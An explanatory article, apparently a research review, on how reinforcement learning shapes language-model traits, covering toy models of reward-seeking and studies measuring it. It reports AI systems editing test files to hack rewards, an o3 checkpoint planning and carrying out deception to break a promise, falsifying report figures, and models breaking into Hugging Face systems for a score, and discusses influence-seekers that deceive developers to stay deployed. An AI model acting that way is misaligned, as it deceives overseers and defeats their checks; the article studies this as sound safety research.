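The push is zero at exactly $p = 0.5$. It is towards warmth at 0.51 and towards dryness at 0.49, and in both cases it grows at first as the model moves further from 0.5. It is a guess that Qwen rated its answers this way, but any tendency to prefer its own current style would have a similar effect.

The experiment therefore does not test a fixed reward schedule. The 60 runs shared their prompts, but after the first few updates each had a different reward function, and no outside standard made them converge again. Self-set rewards also tend to become inflated. Africa and Ting, in *Does self-evaluation enable wireheading in language models?*, found that when a model's grades for its own work set its reward, the grades rose substantially without a matching gain in accuracy.

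Chance may have less influence when the reward is fixed. The experiment in *What am I, if not an AI?* rewarded two language models for not identifying themselves as AIs. In most runs, Mistral 7B adopted the same persona, a Catholic American woman. Llama 3.1 8B adopted a wider range of personas, mostly working-class people from rural America. The reward did not specify a persona for either model, so the difference in variation between runs must come mainly from differences between the models before this training.

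### What the starting point decides

Geodesic Research, a group that studies how to prepare models for reinforcement learning, worked through this influence in *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* (2026). The simplest model is an agent with three possible actions. Each action $i$ has a weight $\theta_i$, a reward $r_i$ and a probability

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

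The policy gradient changes each weight in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the agent's average reward. The bracket is the advantage. The factor $\pi_i$ is there because the agent can learn only from actions it takes.

Suppose that actions 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward, $r$, and action 3 earns less. Actions 1 and 2 then have the same advantage, but the likelier of them gets a larger push. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities changes at the rate

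$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(r - \bar r).$$

If action 1 starts out more likely, this is always positive, and the gap keeps growing as long as the agent sometimes takes action 3. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer effect. The table shows an example in which the agent initially fails 90% of the time.

| Stage of training | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
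| Start | 6% | 4% | 90% |
| Failures down to 10% | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| Failures down to 1% | 91% | 8% | 1% |

A lead of 6 to 4 has grown to more than 11 to 1, although the reward never favoured either action. As in the coin example, a larger reward for both actions would only speed up the change.

Geodesic then replaces the actions with motives for completing tasks. One motive is wanting to help, and the other is something else, such as wanting high marks. Both succeed equally often in training, so they earn the same average reward and the mathematics is the same as before. Training produces an agent that mostly wants to help when the agent starts with 6% of the first motive and 4% of the second, and one that mostly doesn't when the numbers are reversed. The success rate would follow the same curve in both runs. The agents would differ only in new situations, where the motives lead to different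 actions.

In this model, the action with the higher reward eventually dominates, but the starting point affects how long that takes. In Geodesic's example, an agent can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and can cheat on all of them undetected, so an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1. The agent starts with 90% failures that earn nothing, 9% honest attempts and 1% cheating. The push towards honesty is $0.09 \times (0.8 - 0.082)$, or about 0.065, while the push towards cheating is only about 0.009. With a learning rate of 1, the agent is honest in about 90% of attempts after about 20 steps, and cheating is still rare.

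As failures disappear, the average reward approaches 0.8 and honest attempts lose their advantage, but cheating still has one. Once no failures remain, the share of cheating grows from 1% to half in about 270 steps, or from 0.1% to half in about 2,530. Making cheating ten times rarer before training therefore means it takes nearly ten times as long to reach half, but doesn't prevent it from getting there.

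Real training uses a limited sample of attempts at each step, so the results depend partly on chance. When Geodesic simulated 20 runs from a point midway between two equally good actions, some ended with the agent choosing one action almost every time, and some with it choosing the other. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this variation. Even a starting point that is safe according to the exact calculation can go wrong if the agent happens to cheat early. If the agent cheats on 1% of attempts, for instance, the chance of it cheating at least once is 15% in a batch of 16 attempts and 80% over ten such batches.

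Geodesic stresses that these models don't prove anything about language models, because they involve a single task and three options, while real networks also generalise from one task to another. Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, came closer to a real case by fine-tuning language models to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, each of whom was right on only one of two sets of questions. Rewarding correct answers on Bob's set made the model answer almost always as Bob. Its accuracy rose on that set and fell to 0% on Alice's, though both sets contained the same underlying questions. Rewarding correct answers on Alice's set had the opposite effect. The model hadn't forgotten the answers, and the choice of rewarded questions determined which character it kept. The researchers could predict this only because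 they knew both characters in advance.

Developers can also change the starting point much earlier, during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments Geodesic counts among its own, reports that adding more documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data cut a model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

The same rewards can also work on one starting model and do little for another. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded good traits such as truthfulness, which clearly improved GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but had a much weaker effect on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models and that the newer ones had less room to improve.

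### Where Gemini's traits come from

If later rewards mostly amplify what is already there, a model should have many of its final traits before reinforcement learning begins. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compares the publicly released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and so no reinforcement learning.

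The tests covered moral dilemmas for an AI, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and 50,000 anonymous user prompts. In another test, the model had to speed up a program, and an automatic judge recorded how often it cheated. On all of these, the models without reinforcement learning scored very similarly to the finished ones. The researchers had not expected this, and they warn that it may not hold for other families of models or for later versions of Gemini.

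Rewards may still have played a part in these traits despite this result. Other models often write the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and those models may have gone through reinforcement learning themselves, so rewards given to one model can shape the next.

Developers often can't correct a model simply by deleting the bad examples from its supervised fine-tuning data, according to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026). The paper examines three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. It sometimes refused to believe that the year was 2026, it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and it expressed distress when users kept telling it that it was wrong.

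To find the source of these traits, they took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that shows neither the date confusion nor the blackmail, and trained Gemini 3 Flash on them with answers from different models. Both traits remained when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely disappeared with Olmo's original training answers, which came from other companies' models. The distress, however, fell when the prompts changed, almost regardless of which model had written the answers.

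A small share of the prompts was enough to control a trait. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had answers that mentioned a date. When Gemini wrote those answers and the rest came from Olmo's data, the student model doubted the date. When the researchers swapped the sources, the model mostly stopped doubting it. The answers to the 540 prompts that led to role-play influenced blackmail in the same way.

But deleting those same prompts changed almost nothing. Google DeepMind suggests that the remaining answers may contain milder traces that no filter catches, or may fit a particular character so well that the student adopts the character's other traits too. Using the examples to show the student a different way to respond worked better than removing them.

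It is hard for a designer to remove all unwanted traits from an agent before reward training begins. A trait can survive filtering at a low rate, and if it does not reduce the reward, later training does not select against it and may amplify it.

### Predictable weights

Against this evidence of accident and inheritance stands a striking regularity. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied how the weights of 13 language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters change during reinforcement learning. For each table of weights in a model, they subtracted the values before training from the values after it. The difference, $\Delta W$, can always be split into a sum of simple patterns,

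$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where each pattern is a column of numbers $u_i$ multiplied by a row $v_i$, and $\sigma_i$ is its size. Cai and colleagues kept only the largest pattern, scaled it up to match the size of the whole change and added it to the original weights. On average, the resulting models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning problems.

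The largest pattern also moved in a nearly straight line as accuracy improved. A linear fit explained about 91% of the variation on average, and forecasts from early checkpoints had an average error below 5%. In one run with an eight-billion-parameter model, Cai and colleagues stopped after 40% of the training, when average accuracy on six sets of problems was 46.3%. They extended the line and reached 53.3% without further training, compared with 53.4% for the full run. With two other training methods, the extended line gave accuracy about two percentage points below that of the full run.

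Supervised fine-tuning showed neither regularity, and it changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much as reinforcement learning did. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that supervised fine-tuning accounts for many of Gemini's traits. But the size of a change in weights is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, since a single, very small pattern accounted for nearly all the gains in reasoning.

These forecasts extend the path of a run that is already under way, but a designer choosing a schedule has to know before training where the path will lead. The forecasts also cover only accuracy on reasoning problems, and two models with different goals could be equally accurate. Cai and colleagues did not test whether the largest pattern reproduces a model's honesty or its choices when goals conflict, and the smaller patterns they discarded could affect both.

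An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its weights follow a perfectly straight path during training. In the earlier coin example, the first update was enough to predict the final balance between the two weights. But predicting that the agent would run away from a coin on the left also required knowing which feature each weight responded to.

Training can also change direction. In Geodesic's example of honest work and cheating, the first 20 steps lead steadily towards honesty, so a forecast based on them would miss the later shift to cheating. A designer would learn more by tracking how often a model shows each trait and which training pressures change that rate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring those pressures. Apollo's researchers developed it with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research and checked it on several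 models and training set-ups.

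## Whether training teaches agents to seek reward itself

A reward-seeking agent chooses actions because it expects them to earn reward or a good grade. This trait could help it in nearly all tasks, while some other traits help in only a few.

### The selection argument

When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, running to the right stopped earning full reward, and agents trained on the new levels learned to get the coin. Each new kind of training task similarly rules out some substitute goals. An agent that has to play games, write programs and answer exam questions can't earn high reward on all of them with a goal as narrow as "go right", but it could by working out what each task rewards and then doing that. If agents become more likely to learn this strategy as the variety of tasks grows, designers who vary their training to avoid accidental goals will tend to produce the same unwanted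 goal, which is to seek reward itself.

More varied training tasks would not remove reward-seeking. Moving the coin away from the wall lets training distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that heads for the wall, because only the coin earns reward. No training task can distinguish seeking reward from seeking what earns reward in this way, because the two always coincide. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that training has nothing to penalise when an agent correctly guesses what its grader wants.

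An agent that wants what its designers want would also earn full reward, provided they reward the right things. An agent with a separate habit for every task would too. *Physics of RL* (2026) describes the extreme case of an agent that has memorised a table of good actions for every training environment and never thinks about reward. Selection for reward can't favour one of these agents over another once they all succeed, so for training to favour reward-seeking, it must have some advantage before that point.

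Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favor reward-seeking because a goal that applies to every task gets reinforced in all of them, whereas a habit that helps with one task gets reinforced only there. This is plausible, but the size of the advantage depends on how much of what an agent learns in one task carries over to others.

### A toy model of the competition

*Physics of RL* turns this into mathematics. The model sorts an agent's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with such reasoning, $a$ their success rate, and $b$ the success rate of ordinary attempts. The expected reward is then

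$$J = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

All three quantities can change. If $z$, $x$ and $y$ are the log-odds of $p$, $a$ and $b$ (so that $p = \sigma(z)$, and so on), following the gradient of $J$ on a single task gives equations of the form

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)(a-b), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha\, p\, a(1-a), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \beta\,(1-p)\, b(1-b).$$

Under the left-hand equation, reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it succeeds more often than the alternative. The difference $a - b$ is the skill gap. In the other two equations, each skill improves faster the more often the agent uses it, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which the post calls learnabilities, set how quickly practice improves each skill.

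On a single task, reward-seeking can win out in two ways. It may start with a higher success rate than ordinary attempts at the task and keep its lead because ordinary skill improves slowly. Or it may start with the same success rate and improve fast enough to pull ahead. Otherwise, because ordinary attempts are far more common at first, the agent gets nearly all its practice from them, and their success rate overtakes that of reward-seeking.

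For many tasks, the model also includes transfer between them. If the agent reasons about reward more often in one environment, it does so somewhat more often in similar ones, and skills can also transfer.

Suppose that an agent reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts. These reward-seeking attempts succeed 60% of the time and ordinary ones 20%, but practice raises the ordinary rate steadily to 60% over 1,000 steps. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that the reward-seeking success rate stays fixed and that ordinary skill doesn't carry over between tasks. An update on one task changes the log-odds of reward-seeking on every other task by a tenth as much as on that task. With $N$ tasks trained in parallel, the push towards reward-seeking is then $1 + 0.1(N-1)$ times as strong as with one. At a learning rate of 0.1, reward-seeking attempts make up the following shares of all attempts when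 the ordinary success rate reaches 60%.

| Number of tasks | Share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 11 | 1.6% |
| 31 | 4.3% |
| 41 | 16% |
| 51 | nearly 90% |

With 31 tasks, a designer who checked the agent would see a rare quirk, but with 51 that quirk would be the agent's usual behavior. The difference would be larger in the full model, because each skill improves with use.

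The number of tasks needed depends on how rare reward-seeking is at the start. In the left-hand equation, while $p$ is small, $1/p$ falls at a rate that doesn't depend on $p$. It has to fall from 100 if the agent starts at 1%, and from 1,000 if it starts at 0.1%. In this example, reward-seeking reaches half of all attempts with about 45 tasks in the first case and about 500 in the second. *Physics of RL* found the same kind of trade-off in simulations. The boundary between the two outcomes was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, and reward-seeking still tended to rise with variety when the tasks differed in difficulty and similarity. Making the trait rarer before training therefore delays reward-seeking, much as it delayed cheating in *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics*, but enough variety can cancel the delay.

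These results depend on assumptions that nobody has confirmed in real models. The simulations assumed that reward-seeking has a skill advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. One commenter objected that thinking about reward takes effort, and that if it also requires ordinary skill in each task, an agent would do better to develop that skill directly. Another noted that context-specific motives may make the best strategies easier to notice and learn. The mathematics also applies equally to anything general that carries over well between tasks, such as arithmetic, whether or not it has to do with reward.

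The post proposes testing the assumptions on small language models first. Researchers could give a model a known skill gap on some tasks, make it reason about reward often enough for the effect to show, and then measure whether the share grows as the equations predict. Testing the assumptions on an existing large training run would be hopeless, according to the post, because nobody could isolate any one of them.

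### Breaking a change into its causes

In December 2026, Apollo Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring training pressures. It splits the change in how often a model shows a trait into contributions from each pressure. It is meant to help developers find which pressure makes an unwanted trait more common, so they can remove the cause.

The toy model shows why such a breakdown would be useful. In the example with 51 tasks, updates on any one task push the agent towards reward-seeking on that task, and updates on each of the other 50 push it a tenth as much. Together, the other 50 supply five sixths of the push. A developer who found reward-seeking in one programming task and corrected the reward there would leave most of the cause in place.

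Measuring the pressures could also help settle whether variety itself makes reward-seeking more likely, as *Physics of RL* proposes, or whether the extra training that comes with it does. In the table above, every added task came with its own 1,000 steps, so the agents with more tasks also trained for longer. If a total of 1,000 steps is instead divided among very many tasks, the agent gets little practice at each, so reward-seeking keeps its lead of 40 percentage points almost throughout, rather than a lead that shrinks from 40 to 0 and averages 20. But nearly all of the push on each task then comes from updates on other tasks. In this example, variety strengthens the push only if more than half the effect of an update carries over to other tasks. If only a tenth carries over, variety weakens the push to a fifth of what it was.

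The effect of task variety in a given run therefore depends on how much learning carries over between tasks. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model on different numbers of tasks, keeping the total number of steps the same, and compare how much each copy came to care about its grader.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Measuring how strongly a model aims to satisfy its grader is hard, because a model that aims to satisfy its users behaves the same way whenever the grader rewards what users want. A model's written reasoning sometimes shows which aim it has. One prompt asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for a random odd number, but also contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and gave an even number. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, Højmark and colleagues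 found explicit reasoning about graders in 30–32% of transcripts from two o3 checkpoints, and final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

But a model may act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, or write about the grader and then do something else. Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt doesn't solve this, because some models treat such a prompt as a test and side with the user, expecting the real graders to reward that.

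Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbook pages, that presented an invented situation as fact. They then trained the models to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents described what various parties wanted but never showed an AI acting on those wishes, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

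The beliefs mostly concerned matters of taste in Python code: whether to build a list with a comprehension (a single compact line) or a longer loop, whether to put text in single or double quotes, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop. A preference could be attributed to the automatic grader used in training, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, or European Union law. The last was a control and took the form of an invented "Digital Code Clarity Act".

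Each comparison needed two parties with opposite preferences. In early trials with only one, Højmark and colleagues had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that serves users could likewise assume that they want whatever the grader wants. So one copy of the model learned that the grader wants a certain feature, such as comprehensions, and that the other party wants the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If the feature appears in a share $r_1$ of the first copy's programs and a share $r_2$ of the second copy's, the measure of reward-seeking is the difference in log-odds,

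$$\log\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \log\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}.$$ A general liking for comprehensions raises both terms and largely cancels out. What remains is the model's tendency to follow the grader instead of the other party. About 4,600 documents described each party's preference, and each copy trained on two such sets, with equal amounts of text for both parties.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. For the version trained to please the grader, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed the share of comprehensions by 81 percentage points. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average when the two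 disagreed. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its training, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. It had still moved towards the users compared with the original.

### Four checkpoints of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI had used to improve o3's abilities. The run included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three coding preferences, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested all 144 copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

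On average, later checkpoints followed the grader more when it conflicted with the users, the leadership or EU law. When two of those other parties disagreed, the result changed little over the run, so later checkpoints probably weren't just more responsive to documents about anyone's wishes. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on tasks that involved a promise, but smaller and uncertain for some pairs on longer programming exercises and on a set that mixed coding with moral dilemmas. Højmark and colleagues also tested other explanations, such as longer reasoning giving the model more chances to recall the documents, and found that none accounted for the rise.

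A preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't complete the task without that tool.

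| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The gap was also small early and large late in a second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report.

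The late checkpoint already broke promises before it read the documents, and believing that the grader rewards completing the task left the rate about the same. Only the belief that the grader rewards honesty changed the rate much. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its original level, possibly because they made honesty more prominent. The result is therefore good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewards, but weaker evidence about how dishonest reinforcement learning had made it.

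In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking case, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, made the promise, and called its plan deception before carrying it out. Confusion about what the developers wanted does not easily explain this behavior.

### Models trained to cheat

The researchers also measured gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, two models that Redwood Research had trained on automatically checked coding tasks. Both had learned to edit the files that contained the tests. This is reward hacking, which means getting high reward through a flaw in how reward is given, without doing the intended task.

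Training both models to hack made them follow the grader's preference between comprehensions and loops more closely. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's staff had independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster. The documents never mentioned test files, so the hacking models had apparently learned something broader than a trick for passing tests.

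Here a designer could have predicted the direction of the change, but not its size. The same kind of training produced an increase of 53 points in one model and 13 in the other. Part of the difference may be because the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which are less relevant to Kimi K2.5, a model from another company.

### A replication that found nothing

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a study done while its author was taking a course in AI safety engineering, applied the method to Olmo 3. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check. Olmo 3 suits such a study because its developer, Ai2, published checkpoints from before and after this stage, as described in *Olmo 3*. The effect did not replicate, as the model was no more inclined to side with its grader after reinforcement learning than before.

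The Olmo 3 result counts against the idea that any training with automatic rewards produces reward-seekers. It is weaker evidence about o3, because Olmo 3 went through a different, openly documented process. OpenAI's run was part of producing a frontier model, and the rise appeared across checkpoints within that run. If reward-seeking increases sharply only after enough training on enough tasks, as in the toy model's table, a run that stopped before that point would show almost none.

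The measurement may also have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model could just mean the set-up was poor. Models that repeated the invented facts correctly when asked sometimes failed to recall them during a task. To test for this, someone could train Olmo 3 to hack its rewards, as Redwood did with gpt-oss-120b, and apply the same documents again. If the gap appeared in the hacking version but not in the ordinary one, the method would be working, and the null result would be evidence that the ordinary model lacks the effect.

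Reinforcement learning did make Olmo models more likely to mention in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (2026) tracked how often this happened across training stages. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose substantially with supervised fine-tuning, collapsed when the developers next trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in the successor Olmo 3.1, roughly doubled it. This doesn't contradict vigji's result, because a model can recognize a test without trying to score well on it. But a model needs some concept of a grader to seek reward, and the extra training seems to have made that concept more active. Measuring Olmo 3.1 with the documents would show whether the model had also begun to act on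 it.

### What reward hacking proves

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses a few cases to distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking. In a well-known experiment, an agent playing a boat race circled to collect points instead of finishing. It was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of reward and so could not have been seeking it. By contrast, a language model may see that it could write the expected answers straight into its program, work out that a grader would probably notice, and so solve the task properly. That model is seeking reward without hacking it, and in training it looks just like an honest one.

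Meinke, who supervised the o3 experiments, thinks that today's models have fairly consistently become reward-seekers. As evidence, Meinke cites an incident in which models broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a high score. Training had surely never rewarded that particular action, so a habit of repeating rewarded actions would not explain the break-in.

Turner argued in a 2022 essay that training by reward does not generally produce agents that want reward. *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* defends that claim by separating two behaviors that are both called "reward hacking". In the first, which Turner calls specification gaming, an agent satisfies the specification in an unintended way, for example by writing the expected answers into its program. In the second, an agent pursues the reward signal itself, for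 example by rewriting its own reward function or searching for whatever input makes the reward model's output highest. Nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, while the 2022 essay was about the second behavior.

The best direct test so far supported Turner's view. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, researchers rewarded a model for increasingly serious forms of gaming, then gave it the chance to modify its own reward function. It did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. Turner also doubts that a model's written reasoning can settle whether it seeks reward. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do this" might loosely mean "to do this well", be copying a phrase from stories about AI, or want reward only as a step towards some other goal.

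Turner's claim and the o3 results are compatible. In the coding experiments, the model completed the task whichever quotation marks it used. In the promise experiment, following the grader meant completing the task dishonestly. None of these experiments made the model choose between getting reward and doing the task, which is the choice Turner uses to define a reward optimiser. A model could care strongly about passing whatever check it expects without caring about the number the check produces.

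A commenter on Turner's post held a similar view. The commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, and thought it wanted to "solve the task" only in certain coding contexts. But if that drive kept growing, the commenter argued, it would make reinforcement learning dangerous for much the same reasons as a pure desire for reward. Both are failures for a designer trying to choose an agent's values, but they call for different remedies, because an agent that wants to pass checks may respond to better ones, while an agent that wants reward itself has a reason to attack them.

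### Kinds of reward-seeker

Redwood Research argues that "wants reward" can mean several different things, and that an agent that wanted any one of them would earn the same reward in ordinary training.

The classic reward-seeker wants a high total reward for the current episode. Another possible agent cares only about the return that follows its present action, the quantity $G_t$ in the policy-gradient update. Language models usually receive one reward at the end of an episode, so without discounting every action has the same return and the two agents behave identically. They behave differently when training reinforces each action separately, for example by adding an overseer's approval of an action only to that action's return. An agent that cares about the whole episode would then give up some approval for its present action if its other actions gained more, while an agent that cares only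 about the present action's return would not. Redwood thinks the second agent might be safer, since a single action is unlikely to be enough to take over anything, and developers could encourage it by adding approval in this way.

An influence-seeker, finally, wants to keep its influence on what the deployed model does, and will give up reward if that helps. For example, it might decline to cheat for reward if cheating would lead the developers to withdraw the model. Redwood distinguishes all of these from schemers, which want to be deployed only as a means to some further, long-term goal. A schemer has to work out repeatedly that pleasing the grader serves this goal. Training never requires that extra reasoning, so it may fade or never develop.

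Højmark and colleagues' measurement can't distinguish these agents, since all of them would follow a grader that has power over them. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a common reaction to o3's reasoning at the end of its capabilities training was that the model was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and therefore less worrying. That may be right, but a large gap between the two sets of documents wouldn't confirm it, because the gap would look the same if o3 had wanted influence.

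### Telling them apart

Redwood proposes "honest tests", in which developers give the model real control over its own weights and training on an isolated computer, truthfully tell it so, and watch what it does. In theory, an agent that wants reward for the current episode would set its reward to the maximum, because it doesn't care what happens to it afterwards. An influence-seeker would refrain, since developers might not deploy a model that had done this. A model that wants what its developers want would also refrain, so distinguishing it from an influence-seeker requires a further test, such as a chance to stay in use by deceiving its developers. The table shows what each kind of agent should do if its motives are pure, which they rarely will be in practice.

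| What the agent pursues | Does it follow a changed belief about the grader? | Does it set its own reward to the maximum in an honest test? | Does it deceive developers to stay in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits that earned reward in training | Hardly | No | No |
| What its developers want | No, if they disagree with the grader | No | No |
| Passing whatever check it expects | Yes | Probably not | Only if a check rewards it |
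| Reward for the current episode | Yes | Yes | Only if it raises the current reward |
| Influence on what the deployed model does | Yes, if the grader decides what survives | No | Yes |

Turner has said his view would be refuted if a model trained in the standard way, without being told to maximise reward or shown how, chose reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, in many kinds of situation. The model would also have to interfere with the reward itself, not just find an unintended solution. A stronger version of the test requires the same result in a model whose training data contained no writing about AI and reward. A model trained on many stories about AI that seeks reward might only be imitating them, in which case its goal would have come more from the pretraining data than from the reward schedule.

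Honest tests work only if the model believes them. A model that suspects the developers will step in and train against whatever it does has a reason to behave well, whatever its values. Redwood suggests that developers build a record of honesty with their models, but admits this may not be enough. Adding the tests to training would make the problem worse, because training would remove the reward-seekers that trust the tests and favour those that don't, along with influence-seekers, which would pass anyway. Using the reward schedule this way to remove an unwanted value could therefore leave the designer with one that is harder to detect.

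## Rewarding good conduct in language models

Designers can pick a trait they want, such as honesty, reward it in many conversations, and check whether the model is also honest in situations that the training never covered. The strongest evidence that this can work comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained on one narrow kind of misconduct, such as writing insecure code, can become deceptive or harmful in unrelated situations. The OpenAI team wanted to know whether good conduct spreads in the same way.

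### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

The researchers chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness about uncertainty, fairness, avoidance of unnecessary risk, and corrigibility (staying open to correction by people). A language model then wrote each training conversation from descriptions of a trait and one of twelve domains, such as health, law, education or engineering. Truthfulness might mean withdrawing an unsupported claim about a treatment in a medical conversation, or keeping measured results apart from assumed ones in a scientific conversation.

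The team wanted hard cases where neither ordinary helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be a good answer, because interests conflicted, facts were uncertain or the user was pressing for the wrong thing. In one example, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a visit in 50 minutes. Changing the brightness means updating the robots' firmware while most of them are at work. Each conversation had its own marking criteria. In this one, an answer earned credit for choosing the least risky plan that would work, including a way to abort or undo any update, and stating the remaining risk plainly.

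These conversations made up only 5% of the reinforcement learning, and the rest was a standard mixture of tasks. A comparison model began from the same starting point and used the same computing power, but trained on the standard mixture alone. On new conversations of the same kind, which tested seven of the traits, the comparison model scored 0.406 out of 1 and the trait-trained model scored 0.607.

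### Results outside the training conversations

Any successful training should improve a model's results on new conversations of the same kind, so the researchers also used 53 evaluations unrelated to how they built their data, covering deception, scheming, reward hacking, safety and health. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

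Two further runs used different domains for training and testing. In the first, the 5% contained nothing about health or science, and the model still improved on health evaluations. In the second, the 5% contained only conversations about health, and the researchers tested the model on other subjects. It scored higher than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations, and its average across all 19 was 11.3 points higher. The table shows four of the results, where a higher score means better conduct.

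| Evaluation | Standard training | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking in impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The difference in the last row could easily be chance. The difference in the first row is harder to dismiss, since learning to talk carefully about medicines gives a model no practice in programming. Jagadeesh and colleagues think that rewards of this kind act on a model's general character, much as Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed in their account of personas. If so, rewarding good conduct in one well-chosen domain can change conduct in others.

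Good conduct doesn't seem to be a single trait, because models that do well on one evaluation have only a weak tendency to do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and found an average rank correlation of 0.107, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two evaluations put the models in the same order. The relation is probably real, since the average stayed between −0.019 and 0.029 when they shuffled the scores at random. But it is too weak for a designer who sees a model become more honest to assume that it has also become more cautious or fairer.

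### The same conversations with a different reward

The gains might have come from the conversations themselves rather than the rewards. To test this, the researchers trained another model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead of the traits. This model did no better than the comparison model on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven.

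This is the paper's most useful result for a designer. In CoinRun, moving the coin changed the agent's goal even though the reward stayed the same. In the OpenAI experiment, the situations stayed the same and the outcome depended on what the developers chose to reward.

When the researchers kept only questions that both models had answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so more frequent refusals alone don't explain its higher scores. It refused in 23.9% of cases on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the other model, and refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The model did not lose ability either, as its score on a benchmark of realistic software engineering rose from 0.234 to 0.305.

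The published margins of error cover variation between test answers but not between training runs, so a designer can't use them to estimate how different the model would have been with another random seed. Other experiments have found large differences between models that were trained with different seeds but looked alike on ordinary tests.

### Pressure from prompts and from later training

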